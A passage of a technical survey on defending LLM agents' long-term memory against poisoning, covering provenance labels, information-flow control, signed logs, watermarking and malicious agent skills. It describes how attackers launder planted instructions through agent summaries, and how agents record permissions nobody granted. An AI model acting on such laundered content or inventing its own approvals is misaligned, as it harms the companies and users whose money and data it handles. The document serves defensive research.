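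Logging lookups makes an attack traceable but not easy to detect. Leong also ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which the agent's task was to email its team, often using stored facts such as a deadline. The detector flagged 24.7% of these sessions when looking up stored facts was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. If one session in a hundred were an attack, even the lower rate would produce about 25 false alarms for each attack caught.

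In a separate test, a rule combining the lookup pattern with a check for recipients outside the company still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors. An earlier version of the paper had recommended the pattern as a first filter before such a check, but Leong withdrew that advice.

The log also needs to record what each lookup returned. In one experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Leong put the false rule in the prompt but not in the memory store, and ran 108 sessions. The agent requested a stored value in 15 of them. In ten of these it got back only unrelated facts, and in four it asked for entries that didn't exist. In the remaining one, it read back the rule, which it had just saved itself. A log containing only the names and times of tool calls would show a memory lookup in all 15, suggesting that the agent had acted on stored information.

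The framework can fix this by logging each retrieval as a separate event, whether or not the model asked for it. Leong notes that OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, already defines event types for retrieval and memory operations, separate from those for tool calls. Wang and colleagues propose that the event include the query, the entries returned, their ranking scores and whatever used them next.

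The event should also include each entry's version and the exact text the framework put into the prompt, since a system may add text after the search, as Memora did in *MemoryDojo*. If every payment trace contains the full event, the investigator can find each payment made while the Harlow summary was in the prompt. Showing that the summary caused a payment would require a separate estimate of its influence.

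## Can a record of origin survive rewriting by a language model?

An investigator can follow the Harlow summary back to the attacker's document, but the agent doesn't do this before it pays an invoice. The agent sees only its own, validly signed summary, and nothing in the prompt shows that the account number came from outside the company. To stop the payment, software would have to attach a trust label to the document, copy it to the summary, and keep copying it to whatever the agent writes next. (A trust label marks whether an entry descends from trusted or untrusted sources.)

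Language models often drop the origin of information when they write memories. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page containing an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up a monitor. The model stores this as "user workflow memory", and in later sessions it looks like the user's own habit. They tested six open models on cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. The prompt asked for helpful memories without tracking sources. In 96% to 100% of the malicious cases, depending on the model, the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation.

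These memories didn't always cause harm straight away. With one small model, 99% of the memories had lost the record of their origin, but the attacker's action followed in only 8% of cases. So a low attack success rate doesn't show that the memory system keeps track of its sources.

Asking the model to mention the source in the memory didn't stop attacks. In a set of synthetic cases, they succeeded 97% of the time with such notes and 87% without them. The source label has to be stored outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it, and ordinary code has to check it before the agent acts.

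*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two ways to lose an origin besides summarising. A trusted tool may return an attacker's content, as a supplier-lookup tool would if a clerk had copied Harlow's false bank details into its database. An attacker may also plant the same claim in several places, so that the sources seem to confirm one another.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents that create permissions nobody gave when they update their own memory, even without an attacker. For example, a user might approve one payment and the agent might record a standing approval. A trust label wouldn't catch this mistake, because the only source is the user.

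### Marking everything written after untrusted reading

The simplest defence is whole-context marking. Once an agent has read anything untrusted, the software marks everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted and refuses sensitive actions that depend on it. The software treats everything in the prompt as having influenced everything in the output, so nobody has to estimate which source influenced which sentence.

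This approach comes from information-flow control, in which software labels data and derives each result's label from those of its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called Fides. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. A language model's answer takes the combined label of its whole context, because the software can't trace exactly which parts of the context affected the answer. Fides allows a consequential tool call, such as a bank transfer, only if a policy check finds that the call is trusted.

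The researchers measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, whole-context marking | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Fides, with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy permitted. But whole-context marking halved the success rate on workspace tasks and lowered it even more on banking and Slack tasks. The success rate on travel tasks barely fell, because the policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as they didn't leak anything confidential.

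Fides recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools can read it and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. This doesn't help when the task is to follow a document's instructions, so Fides still refuses many of the banking tasks.

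Fides also loses its labels when a run ends, as Ouyang and Hou point out. Its formal model includes labels on stored data, but Costa and colleagues tested only single runs. If the accounts-payable agent saved its summary in one run and read it in another, the summary would no longer have a label.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested whole-context marking that persists across sessions. Their email assistant marks any memory it writes after reading the inbox. Once the assistant retrieves a marked memory or reads the inbox, it can't send email for the rest of that session. In tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, this defence cut the success rate of attacks meant to steal personal data from at least 80% to zero on each of four memory systems.

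The average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task fell from 99% to 71% with a searchable store of past conversations, and from 94% to 65% with Mem0. The loss was uneven across tasks, because the assistant could no longer read an email and then reply to it. An accounts-payable agent's success rate would fall further, since it does little except read and pay outsiders' invoices. Das and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases where the marking is complete, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes tainted content into an unmarked memory.

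*PerMIT* (2026) applies the idea of hidden variables to long-term memory. The main model receives only a reference to an untrusted memory, never its text, so an instruction planted there can't change the model's plan. Nobody can edit a stored memory, and trust can rise only when the system writes a new one. The defence depends on the check for whether a hidden value is safe to use.

### Labels that follow the parents

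MemLineage, the design that Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, tries to avoid blocking so much. It marks a memory as untrusted only if an untrusted source appears to have influenced it. Each entry has one of four trust levels, and a higher number means more risk:

- 0: trusted, such as a user's own prompt
- 1: derived from trusted entries
- 2: derived from untrusted entries
- 3: external, such as a web page or a supplier's document

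When the agent writes a new entry, the software records the entries that were in the model's context as the new entry's parents. If the agent doesn't name any parents, the software uses the results of the latest memory search. It then gives each parent *p* of the new entry *c* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how strongly that parent influenced the new entry's text.

The new entry takes the riskiest level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

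trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

If no parent exceeds the threshold, the entry gets level 0, trusted.

Suppose the company has stored the vendor document at level 3 and the purchase order at level 0. The summary draws on the document with weight 0.8 and the purchase order with weight 0.6, and the threshold is 0.3. Both parents count, so the summary gets level 3. Adding more genuine purchase orders wouldn't change this, because the rule takes the maximum rather than an average. But if the document's weight were 0.2, only the purchase order would count and the summary would become trusted.

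Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of strong edges. If each entry in a chain p₀, p₁, …, pₖ is a parent of the next, p₀ has level 2 or higher, and every edge weight exceeds τ, then pₖ also has level 2 or higher.

The proof is by induction on the length of the chain. With no steps, pₖ is p₀ itself, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for pₖ₋₁. The weight of the edge from pₖ₋₁ to pₖ exceeds τ, so pₖ₋₁ is one of the parents over which the rule takes the maximum. The level of pₖ is therefore at least that of pₖ₋₁, which is 2 or more.

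The theorem holds for any number of sessions and however much the wording changes, but it assumes that every edge is present and strong. Whether that is true depends on the software that records parents and the method that sets the weights.

### The check before a sensitive action

When the agent retrieves a memory, the software puts it in the prompt between markers that include the memory's trust level. If the model then proposes a sensitive action, code reads these markers and finds the memories that match the action's parameters, so the check doesn't rely on the model's account of which memories it used.

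The check also restricts where each parameter may come from. For a bank transfer, for example, the recipient may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside to-do list. If a parameter comes from the wrong kind of source, the operator's policy determines whether the software refuses the call, asks the user, removes the untrusted memories and lets the model try again, or replaces the parameter with a value from a trusted source.

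In the Harlow case, the check would match the account ending 4471 to the summary and stop the payment. If the company also had a trusted bill with Harlow's real account number, the software could substitute that number and pay the invoice. If Harlow really had changed banks and the new account number appeared only in its own letter, the software would have to refuse the payment or ask someone.

### Three ways to set the weights

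The simplest method, Coarse, gives weight 1 to every parent that was in the context. This amounts to whole-context marking, applied to each memory as the agent writes it. It can't give a recorded parent too little weight, but it also marks memories that weren't influenced by the untrusted text in the context.

The second method uses another language model as a judge to score each parent's influence. This should mark fewer harmless memories, but it needs an extra model call for every write. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. Ouyang and Hou pass this text as quoted data, instruct the judge not to follow it, and limit the judge to 20 parents and 2,000 bytes from each. They acknowledge that an attacker might still get it to give low scores. If the connection to the judge fails, the software records a low weight. This is unsafe under their default rule, because an entry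 with only weak parents becomes trusted, though they describe it as the safe choice.

The third method adds up the model's attention to each parent while it writes. Attention is the internal mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its input. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface don't usually provide. Ouyang and Hou describe the method but report no results for it.

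### How a label disappears after five steps

A judge may become less confident as a claim passes through successive summaries. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this by giving the *k*th edge in a chain the weight 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. The table shows whether the untrusted label survives to each step under three thresholds.

| Step k | Weight of the kth edge | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
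| 2 | 0.630 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Kept | Lost | Lost |

With a threshold of 0.3, the label still survives at the third step, where the weight is 0.441. By the fifth step the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.216, and the edge no longer counts. If the entry has no other strong parent, it drops from level 3 to level 0 in one step, and everything the agent later derives from it starts out trusted.

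A higher threshold therefore gives less protection. An operator who tested only one round of summarising would conclude that any threshold below 0.9 was safe. Even with a threshold of 0.1, under this formula the label survives the seventh step, at 0.106, but disappears at the eighth, at 0.074. An agent that condensed its notes once a week would lose the label in eight weeks.

A threshold of zero would keep the label as long as the judge gave the untrusted parent a positive score. But it would also count every other parent with a positive score, which is close to whole-context marking again. How quickly a real judge's scores would fall is unknown. Ouyang and Hou call their formula realistic, but they chose its numbers and didn't measure a judge's scores over a long chain.

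### What the attack tests measured

The main tests ran on a deterministic harness, a program that replays fixed attack sequences without calling a language model. A scripted judge supplied preset weights in the chain-length experiments. The attack tests used coarse weights, so they show that the label can be carried from a document to an action, but not that a judge can set the weights well.

The table gives the attack success rate for three workloads. In the first, modelled on *AgentPoison*, an outsider without a registered key plants records in the memory. In the second, modelled on *MemoryGraft*, the agent's own key signs the bad entries. In the third, the agent summarises an outside source and later acts on the summary, as in the Harlow case.

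| Defence | Planted records | Entries under the agent's key | Agent's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Full lineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sequences are fixed, so each figure is a yes or no, and repeating the test gives the same result. Signatures stopped only the outsider, because the agent's own key is valid in the other two workloads.

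Whole-context marking also blocked all three attacks and, like MemLineage, allowed all four harmless tasks. The two methods differed when trusted and untrusted material appeared together. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 actions the user wanted, including bank transfers, emails, file access and posts to web services. Whole-context marking refused all 13, while MemLineage completed 9 and blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

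This difference comes from the rules about individual parameters, not from the lineage rule alone. Those parameter rules let the software accept a recipient from a trusted bill even when the same prompt contains an untrusted note. A system that marks the whole context could add similar rules if it knew where each parameter came from.

The researchers also ran a small test with live models. In one session, the agent summarised an outside vendor document. In the next, it retrieved only the summary and could send an email that served the attacker. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

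| Model | Attack success without defence | Attack success with MemLineage | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 25% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) | 20 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% (6–51%) | 0% (0–28%) | 10 |

A third model, gpt-5.2, never sent the email, with or without a defence. The results are in the expected direction, but the intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

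In a further test on six banking cases from AgentDojo, the researchers set up an agent that trusted instructions in tool results. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when MemLineage refused bad calls, and four when MemLineage instead replaced bad parameters with trusted ones. Each task takes place in a single session, and the researchers supplied the source labels themselves, so the test covers the check before an action but not whether labels survive in memory.

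### When an edge is missing or too weak

If an untrusted parent is missing from the record, or its weight is too low, the rule ignores it. Ouyang and Hou confirmed this in their harness, where the attack succeeded when the software recorded no parent for a derived entry, when the untrusted parent had a weight of 0.2 against a threshold of 0.3, and when the label faded over five steps. Treating such entries as trusted by default keeps harmless memories usable, but attackers benefit from gaps in the record.

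They propose three stricter settings. An operator can refuse sensitive actions that depend on a memory with no recorded parent, count every edge with a positive weight, or lower the threshold for summaries of summaries. Each one closed the gap it was designed for.

The first setting blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which a user saves an instruction to send an email and the agent later carries it out. The saved instruction has no parent, so the user would have to confirm it again. The other two settings blocked none of the four, but the researchers calculated these results from fixed weights. A real judge might give small positive scores to unrelated documents, and a threshold of zero would then block more harmless tasks.

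Louck tested a strict refusal rule with three live models and a defence modelled on MemLineage. Refusing every action whose origin was unclear cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but it also cut the completion rate of legitimate actions with an unclear origin from 100% to 0%. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the record wrongly listed a trusted source and the defence therefore did not treat the origin as unclear.

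In Louck's main comparison, which used eight models, the lineage defence let through 47% of attacks on average across the three kinds of laundering. Louck wrote this defence as a simplified version of MemLineage, so the figure doesn't measure MemLineage directly. Because the test represented summarising as the loss of the untrusted edge, it shows how much harm follows once an edge is gone, but not how often real software would lose one. With Coarse weights and a complete log of what was in the prompt, MemLineage would have kept the edge from the document to the summary.

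### Finding the source from the text

If the record is incomplete, software can try to work out the source by comparing the output with the inputs. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lenovo system that does this outside the agent's loop, without access to the model's internals. Because the system infers the source, its results are attribution rather than provenance.

For each output sentence, LMLineage finds the best-matching passage in each input document. It does this by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. It then compares the whole sentence with each of these passages and picks the closest. The system uses the similarity score as its confidence in that source and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For one sentence in a recorded session, it assigned 72% to the user's prompt and 28%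 to the model.

The researchers labelled 71 sentences from answers to ten Chinese questions, then scored answers from three other models against those labels. LMLineage correctly identified the type of source (user, web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model. In replays of longer conversations, the figure was about 55% to 63%.

The errors matter for security because the system often confused untrusted web pages with the user's trusted prompt. In 7 of 10 test sessions on another task, it attributed material from a web page to the user's question. A user who asks about a topic tends to use many of the same words as a page about it. In the Harlow case, a clerk's request to update Harlow's payment details might resemble the summary as closely as the attacker's document does.

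Hou and colleagues leave security uses out of scope and don't test the system against anyone trying to mislead it. Their scores could help an investigator decide which of many inputs to read first. Using the scores as weights in MemLineage's rule would be risky, because a wrong match could let an untrusted memory through.

### Keeping the label and confirming the action

Another option is to mark content broadly as untrusted and let people approve particular actions. In Louck's own design, the software labels each entry by the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted however the agent rewords it. A sensitive action can use an untrusted value only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

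Across the same eight models, no attack succeeded against this design, and every legitimate action with two confirmations went ahead. In a related test, removing the option to confirm a value reduced task completion from 96% to 77%. The guarantee depends on the initial labels being correct and the confirmations being independent. To confirm Harlow's new account, the company could use its supplier register and a bank service that checks who owns an account, but the bank's confirmations of past transfers wouldn't count.

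Xu and colleagues apply a similar rule to each claim in a memory, so the same memory can contain both trusted and untrusted sentences. A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source, and payments and other risky actions need a recorded confirmation from the user. No attack got past this check while the labels were intact, but that result is close to guaranteed by the rule's design.

They then damaged the records on purpose. With 20% of the source labels missing, attacks still failed, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. When they instead forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

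## What do signatures and tamper-evident logs prove, and what do they leave open?

A record of origin itself needs protection, because some attacks got past Xu and colleagues' check using forged confirmations. Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage uses signatures to detect changes to a single memory and a log to detect changes to the whole history.

### What a signature covers

The table applies MemLineage's record format to the Harlow summary. The last column shows what an attacker with access to the memory store could do if the signature did not cover that field.

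| Field | Harlow summary | What an attacker could do if it were unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | M-17 | Pass one memory off as another |
| Content | Pay approved orders to the account ending 4471 | Put in a different account |
| Writer | The agent | Credit the memory to the user |
| Hashes of the source and the prompt | Vendor document; intake session | Name a harmless document as the source |
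| Trust level | 3, external | Lower it to 0, trusted |
| Parents and weights | Vendor document 0.8; purchase order 0.6 | Remove the vendor document |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | Back-date the memory |

A random value makes each record unique. The agent signs all these fields together with Ed25519, a common signature method, and attaches the signature to the record. When software retrieves the memory, it checks the signature against the writer's public key. If the check fails, the software drops the memory before its text can reach the prompt.

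A signature covers bytes, so every program has to turn a record into bytes in the same way. If one program put the writer before the trust level and another did the reverse, a genuine signature would fail the check. It is more dangerous for two different records to produce the same bytes, because one signature would then fit both. This could happen if a program joined fields without separators, since "12" and "3" would produce the same bytes as "1" and "23". A canonical encoding prevents both problems by giving each record its own single string of bytes. MemLineage uses canonical CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the form of numbers and lists.

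Programs also have to agree on how to check a signature. For a few degenerate public keys, lenient Ed25519 checkers accept a signature that anyone can produce, over any message, as Mih (2026) warns in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, a draft format for records of agents' actions.

The check also depends on knowing who owns each key. MemLineage keeps a registry that links each principal (a user, agent or tool) to its public key. The registry rejects a second registration for the same principal, and replacing a key takes a separate command. Without these rules, an attacker with partial control of the host machine could attach their own key to an existing name. After a replacement, the operator still needs the old public key, because memories signed before the change would otherwise fail the check.

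### A log of four entries, worked by hand

Unlike a signature, a Merkle log can reveal that someone has deleted a memory, or that a key holder has rewritten one and signed it again. In MemLineage, each memory adds a leaf to the log, and the leaf is the hash of the memory's identifier and signature. The leaves are hashed together in pairs, then the results are hashed the same way, until a single hash called the root remains.

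Real logs use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes. A toy version can combine two numbers by computing the remainder when 3 × left + 7 × right is divided by 97. The leaf values here are made up.

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf A: vendor document | | 23 |
| Leaf B: purchase order | | 58 |
| Leaf C: Harlow summary | | 41 |
| Leaf D: a later note | | 76 |
| AB | 3 × 23 + 7 × 58 = 475 | 87 |
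| CD | 3 × 41 + 7 × 76 = 655 | 73 |
| Root | 3 × 87 + 7 × 73 = 772 | 93 |

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains the summary without revealing the other memories. It consists of the summary's position and two values, 76 and 87. An auditor who has the summary computes its leaf, 41, and combines it with 76 to get 73. The auditor then combines 87 with 73 to get 93, which matches the root. Even for a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

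Now suppose that someone with the agent's key lowers the summary's trust level to 0 and signs it again. The new signature is valid, but it changes the leaf, say from 41 to 12. CD then becomes 83 and the root becomes 66. (The toy formula would let a forger work backwards to a leaf that keeps the root at 93. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

A forger who also controls the log can replace 93 with 66 and issue new proofs that match. Only a copy of the old root, kept somewhere the forger can't reach, exposes the change. MemLineage keeps its root on the machine that runs the agent, and Ouyang and Hou assume that no attacker can alter that machine. Their log therefore protects against someone who tampers with the memory store, but not against the company that operates the agent. Protecting against the company too would require it to send each root to a customer, an auditor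 or a public log.

An outside copy of the root remains useful as the log grows. If four more entries arrive with a combined hash of 20, then 3 × 93 + 7 × 20 = 419, and the new root is the remainder, 31. Anyone who kept 93 needs only the number 20 to confirm that the longer log still begins with the same four entries. Outsiders can also compare roots to check whether the operator has shown them different histories.

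MemLineage also keeps deletions visible. To delete a memory, it adds an entry with the memory's identifier and the reason for deleting it, and leaves the original leaf in place.

A log root published outside the company proves nothing about the period before its publication. A company that waits until after an incident can write any history it likes and then publish the root. A log also cannot reveal a memory that the agent never submitted to it.

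### Six claims about one memory

The table sets out what these mechanisms establish about the Harlow summary.

| Claim | What supports it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed it since signing | Signature over a canonical encoding | It may have been false from the start |
| The agent's key signed it | Signature and key registry | Someone may have stolen or misused the key |
| It was in the log by a given date | Inclusion proof and an outside copy of the root | Other memories may never have entered the log |
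| It derives from these sources | Partly the signature, which preserves the writer's list of parents | The list may be incomplete, or a listed source may have had no influence |
| It is true | Nothing here | Someone has to ask Harlow, through contact details it already trusts |
| It is safe to act on | Nothing here | The company needs a separate check before it pays |

A signing program uses a key to sign whatever data it is given, whether or not the data is true. An attacker who steals the agent's key can therefore sign anything. An attacker who takes over the agent's software doesn't need to copy the key, because the software will sign on request. The Harlow attacker did neither, because the agent signed the laundered summary itself.

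Signatures and logs are still useful after a signing key is stolen, because the operator can list every memory the key signed. The thief can put any date on a new memory, but can't add it to a version of the log whose root hash an outsider already holds. If a memory is dated March but isn't in the log published at the end of March, the operator has good reason to distrust it.

### One standard and several drafts

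Most of these tools predate AI agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has combined them into a general architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement about an artifact, such as a list of a program's components. A transparency service checks the signature, applies its own admission policy, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

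The service also has to log its admission policy and its list of trusted keys, so that an auditor can repeat the checks later. An issuer can register a hash instead of a sensitive document. SCITT doesn't interpret the statements, so a company could use it for agent memories, although the document's examples are about software.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register false statements, in which case a receipt proves only who made them. Issuers can also register some statements and hold back others, so recipients should reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

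Several people have proposed formats that apply these ideas to agents. Mih's draft defines a "capsule", a record of one action and its outcome. The agent's software creates one even when a check blocks the action, because a log of successes alone can't show that the checks ever worked. The capsule also records whether the agent observed the result of a payment or only sent it.

A capsule doesn't explain why the agent acted. Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, proposes adding a reference to the action's permission and a hash of the memory state behind it. The operator can also declare that the decision used no quarantined memories, which are memories the software has set aside because they didn't come from the user. In the Harlow case, a capsule for the first payment would hold hashes of the bank's confirmation and the memory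 state. If the software had quarantined the summary but the operator declared that the decision used no quarantined memories, an auditor with access to the memory records could catch the false declaration. But if the summary had lost its link to the vendor document, the software would have had no reason to quarantine it, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Rampalli warns of this kind of gap under the draft's heading "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty".

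*Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record of what passes from the memory store to the prompt. The software that selects memories signs the exact text it sent, in order, and the number of memories it left out for each of four reasons. This would fill much of the gap Leong found when a framework inserts memories without logging them. Each record must also include a statement that it does not establish whether the model used the text or whether the text led to an action. Ferro and Schrock note that a signed record can preserve poisoned content "with high integrity". *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a common format for the memories themselves.

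These proposals have a very different standing from the SCITT architecture, which Birkholz and colleagues published as a Proposed Standard.

| Document | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture, Birkholz and colleagues | RFC 9943, June 2026 | Proposed Standard with IETF consensus |
| Action capsule, Mih | Draft 06, 24 November 2026 | Individual draft, intended for the standards track; expires 28 May 2027 |
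| Provenance binding, Rampalli | Draft 00, July 2026 | Individual draft, intended as informational; expires 6 January 2027 |
| Memory projection record, Ferro and Schrock | Draft 01, 3 August 2026 | Individual draft, intended as experimental; expires 4 February 2027 |
| Memory architecture, Infantado and Leroux | Draft 00, July 2026 | Individual draft, intended as informational; expires 20 January 2027 |

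Anyone can submit an individual draft, and its intended status is only the author's aim. The IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress, because authors can change or drop them at any time. For example, Rampalli wrote the binding for version 01 of Mih's draft, but version 06 accepts only the newest capsule format, so software built from the binding may not work with software built from version 06.

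### What trusted hardware adds

A signature shows which key signed a memory, but not which program used the key. Some processors can supply that evidence through hardware attestation. They run the program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't normally read or change. The hardware hashes the program's code and signs the hashes, which are called measurements. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the software they expect.

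If the agent's signing key never leaves the isolated area, a valid signature is evidence that the expected code wrote the memory. An administrator then couldn't use the key to rewrite the Harlow summary. Ouyang and Hou mention this as a possible extension of MemLineage but didn't test it. Rampalli's draft leaves the format of such evidence to RATS, an IETF architecture for remote attestation.

Outsiders still have to trust the chip's maker, the isolation and whoever reviewed the code. They may also have to trust a model on another company's servers, since measurements of the agent's software don't cover it. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that a backdoored model could write a harmful memory with a clean lineage. Hardware wouldn't have stopped the Harlow attack either, because the company's own unmodified software wrote the summary, and the hardware would have correctly confirmed that.

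### When the suspect controls the log

Suppose a contractor copies a company's memory store, deletes the company's name and signatures, and claims to have built it. The company can compare the copy with its own logs. If there are no logs, or if an investigator suspects the company wrote them afterwards, the memory store itself may be the only evidence left.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) hides a watermark in the choices an agent makes as it writes memories. Often several choices would do equally well, such as updating either of two notes, linking a new fact to one of several old ones, or writing "likes oat milk" instead of "prefers oat milk". MemMark asks the model for four options and a preference weight for each, then uses a secret key to pick one. Together, the picks encode a 40-bit number that identifies the owner.

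Suppose the model gives four wordings the weights 40, 30, 20 and 10. MemMark assigns them slots 0–39, 40–69, 70–89 and 90–99. The hidden number points to slot 25, and the key and context produce a shift of 55. Adding the two gives slot 80, so the agent stores the third wording. Someone with the key can subtract the shift from that wording's range, 70–89, and learn that the hidden number pointed to a slot between 15 and 34. Each choice narrows down the number a little more.

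To anyone without the key, the shift looks random, so over many choices the agent picks each option about as often as its weight implies. But the weights are the model's estimates, and they may not match how often it would have written each option without MemMark.

The researchers tested MemMark on A-MEM and Graphiti, with three models and ten long conversations from a benchmark called LoCoMo.

| Evidence available | Share of the hidden number recovered |
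|---|---|
| Full log | 100% |
| 90% of the log | 90% |
| 50% of the log | 51% |
| 10% of the log | 8% |
| Memory store only, correct key | 100% |
| Memory store only, wrong key | 15% |

Signed records without a watermark scored 0% only because they contain no hidden number to recover, and an investigator could still check their signatures. The wrong-key rate varied, reaching 35% for one model in the attack tests, so a partial match is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

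"Memory store only" is also a less demanding condition than it sounds, because the store has to include a signed root for each session and, with each memory, the options and weights the model offered and a proof of the choice. A thief who keeps only the text of the memories removes all of this evidence. The tests covered nine kinds of damage that affected up to about half of the evidence, but they did not cover its complete removal.

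With A-MEM, the strongest edits to the evidence cut recovery to 47% on average, and to 35% for the most damaging kind of edit, which is close to the result with a wrong key. Deleting records left recovery at 100%, but that figure counts only the records that survived. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the watermark and tries to remove it while keeping the memories useful.

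The watermark had little effect on average answer quality on LoCoMo, where the score fell from 0.282 to 0.280. Scores rose slightly on A-MEM but fell from 0.249 to 0.235 on Graphiti. In a separate check with one model, A-MEM retrieved 53% of the evidence it needed, down from 60% without the watermark.

MemMark can help show whose agent wrote a memory, but not what the agent had read. In the Harlow case, it would link the summary to the company's agent but not to the vendor document. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a successful check doesn't mean a memory is true or safe.

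## How can the origin of a skill from a public registry be checked?

MemLineage and MemMark protect records that a company's own agent makes. A company that downloads someone else's skill usually gets only a folder of files and whatever the registry (the public site that lists skills) displays with it. To judge the skill's origin, the company needs to know who wrote the files, whether they have changed since anyone reviewed them, and what else the agent will read when it follows them.

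### What the format records

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. This file starts with a block of named fields, followed by the instructions as ordinary text.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Up to 64 lower-case letters, numbers and hyphens, matching the folder's name |
| description | Yes | What the skill does and when to use it |
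| license | No | The licence, or the file that contains it |
| compatibility | No | Products, packages or network access that the skill needs |
| allowed-tools | No | Tools the skill may use with prior approval (experimental) |
| metadata | No | Any other labels the author wants to add |

The specification has no field for a hash, a signature, the traces the skill was derived from or the checks it passed. Its example puts an author and a version number under "metadata", but these are free text that anyone can type. Two publishers can also use the same name. The official validation tool checks only that the fields are well formed, so a skill with a false author would pass.

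Services that compile skills from an agent's own traces, such as Zep's, keep much of the missing record of a skill's origin outside the skill file. If the company in the Harlow case published its payment skill, another company could find out who published it, but not that the procedure came from three payments to an attacker.

Anthropic created the Agent Skills format and gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms support it, and engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain it as individuals. The proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, and versioned releases of the specification, which had no version number until then, according to KIberblick's *Agent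 Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026). Those releases wouldn't give individual skills reliable version numbers.

### How many skills there are to check

The registry skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs, had about 69,000 skills and two million installs in February 2026, according to Vercel's *skills night 69000 ways agents are getting smarter*. By October it had listed a million skills, with nearly 280 million installs, as Jones reports in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement.

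Most of this use is concentrated in a few skills. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), which summarises Vercel's own figures, reports that the top 375 skills account for 62% of installs and the top 1.2% for 94%. A registry could cover most installs by reviewing about 12,000 skills. But nearly half of all skills were installed only once, so they have no body of users who might have noticed a problem.

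A study of 98,380 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. According to the summary by Trent (2026) in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, one attacker accounted for more than half of these, using a template to impersonate well-known brands. The security company Snyk found critical issues in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but it also counted exposed secrets, which an honest author can leave in a skill by accident. Neither figure measures how often people install these skills.

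### The page that changed after review

In June 2026, AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, published a demonstration skill that offered to build a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill's folder contained no malicious code, but the skill sent the agent for setup instructions to a documentation page that AIR controlled. After the skill had passed its checks, AIR changed the page.

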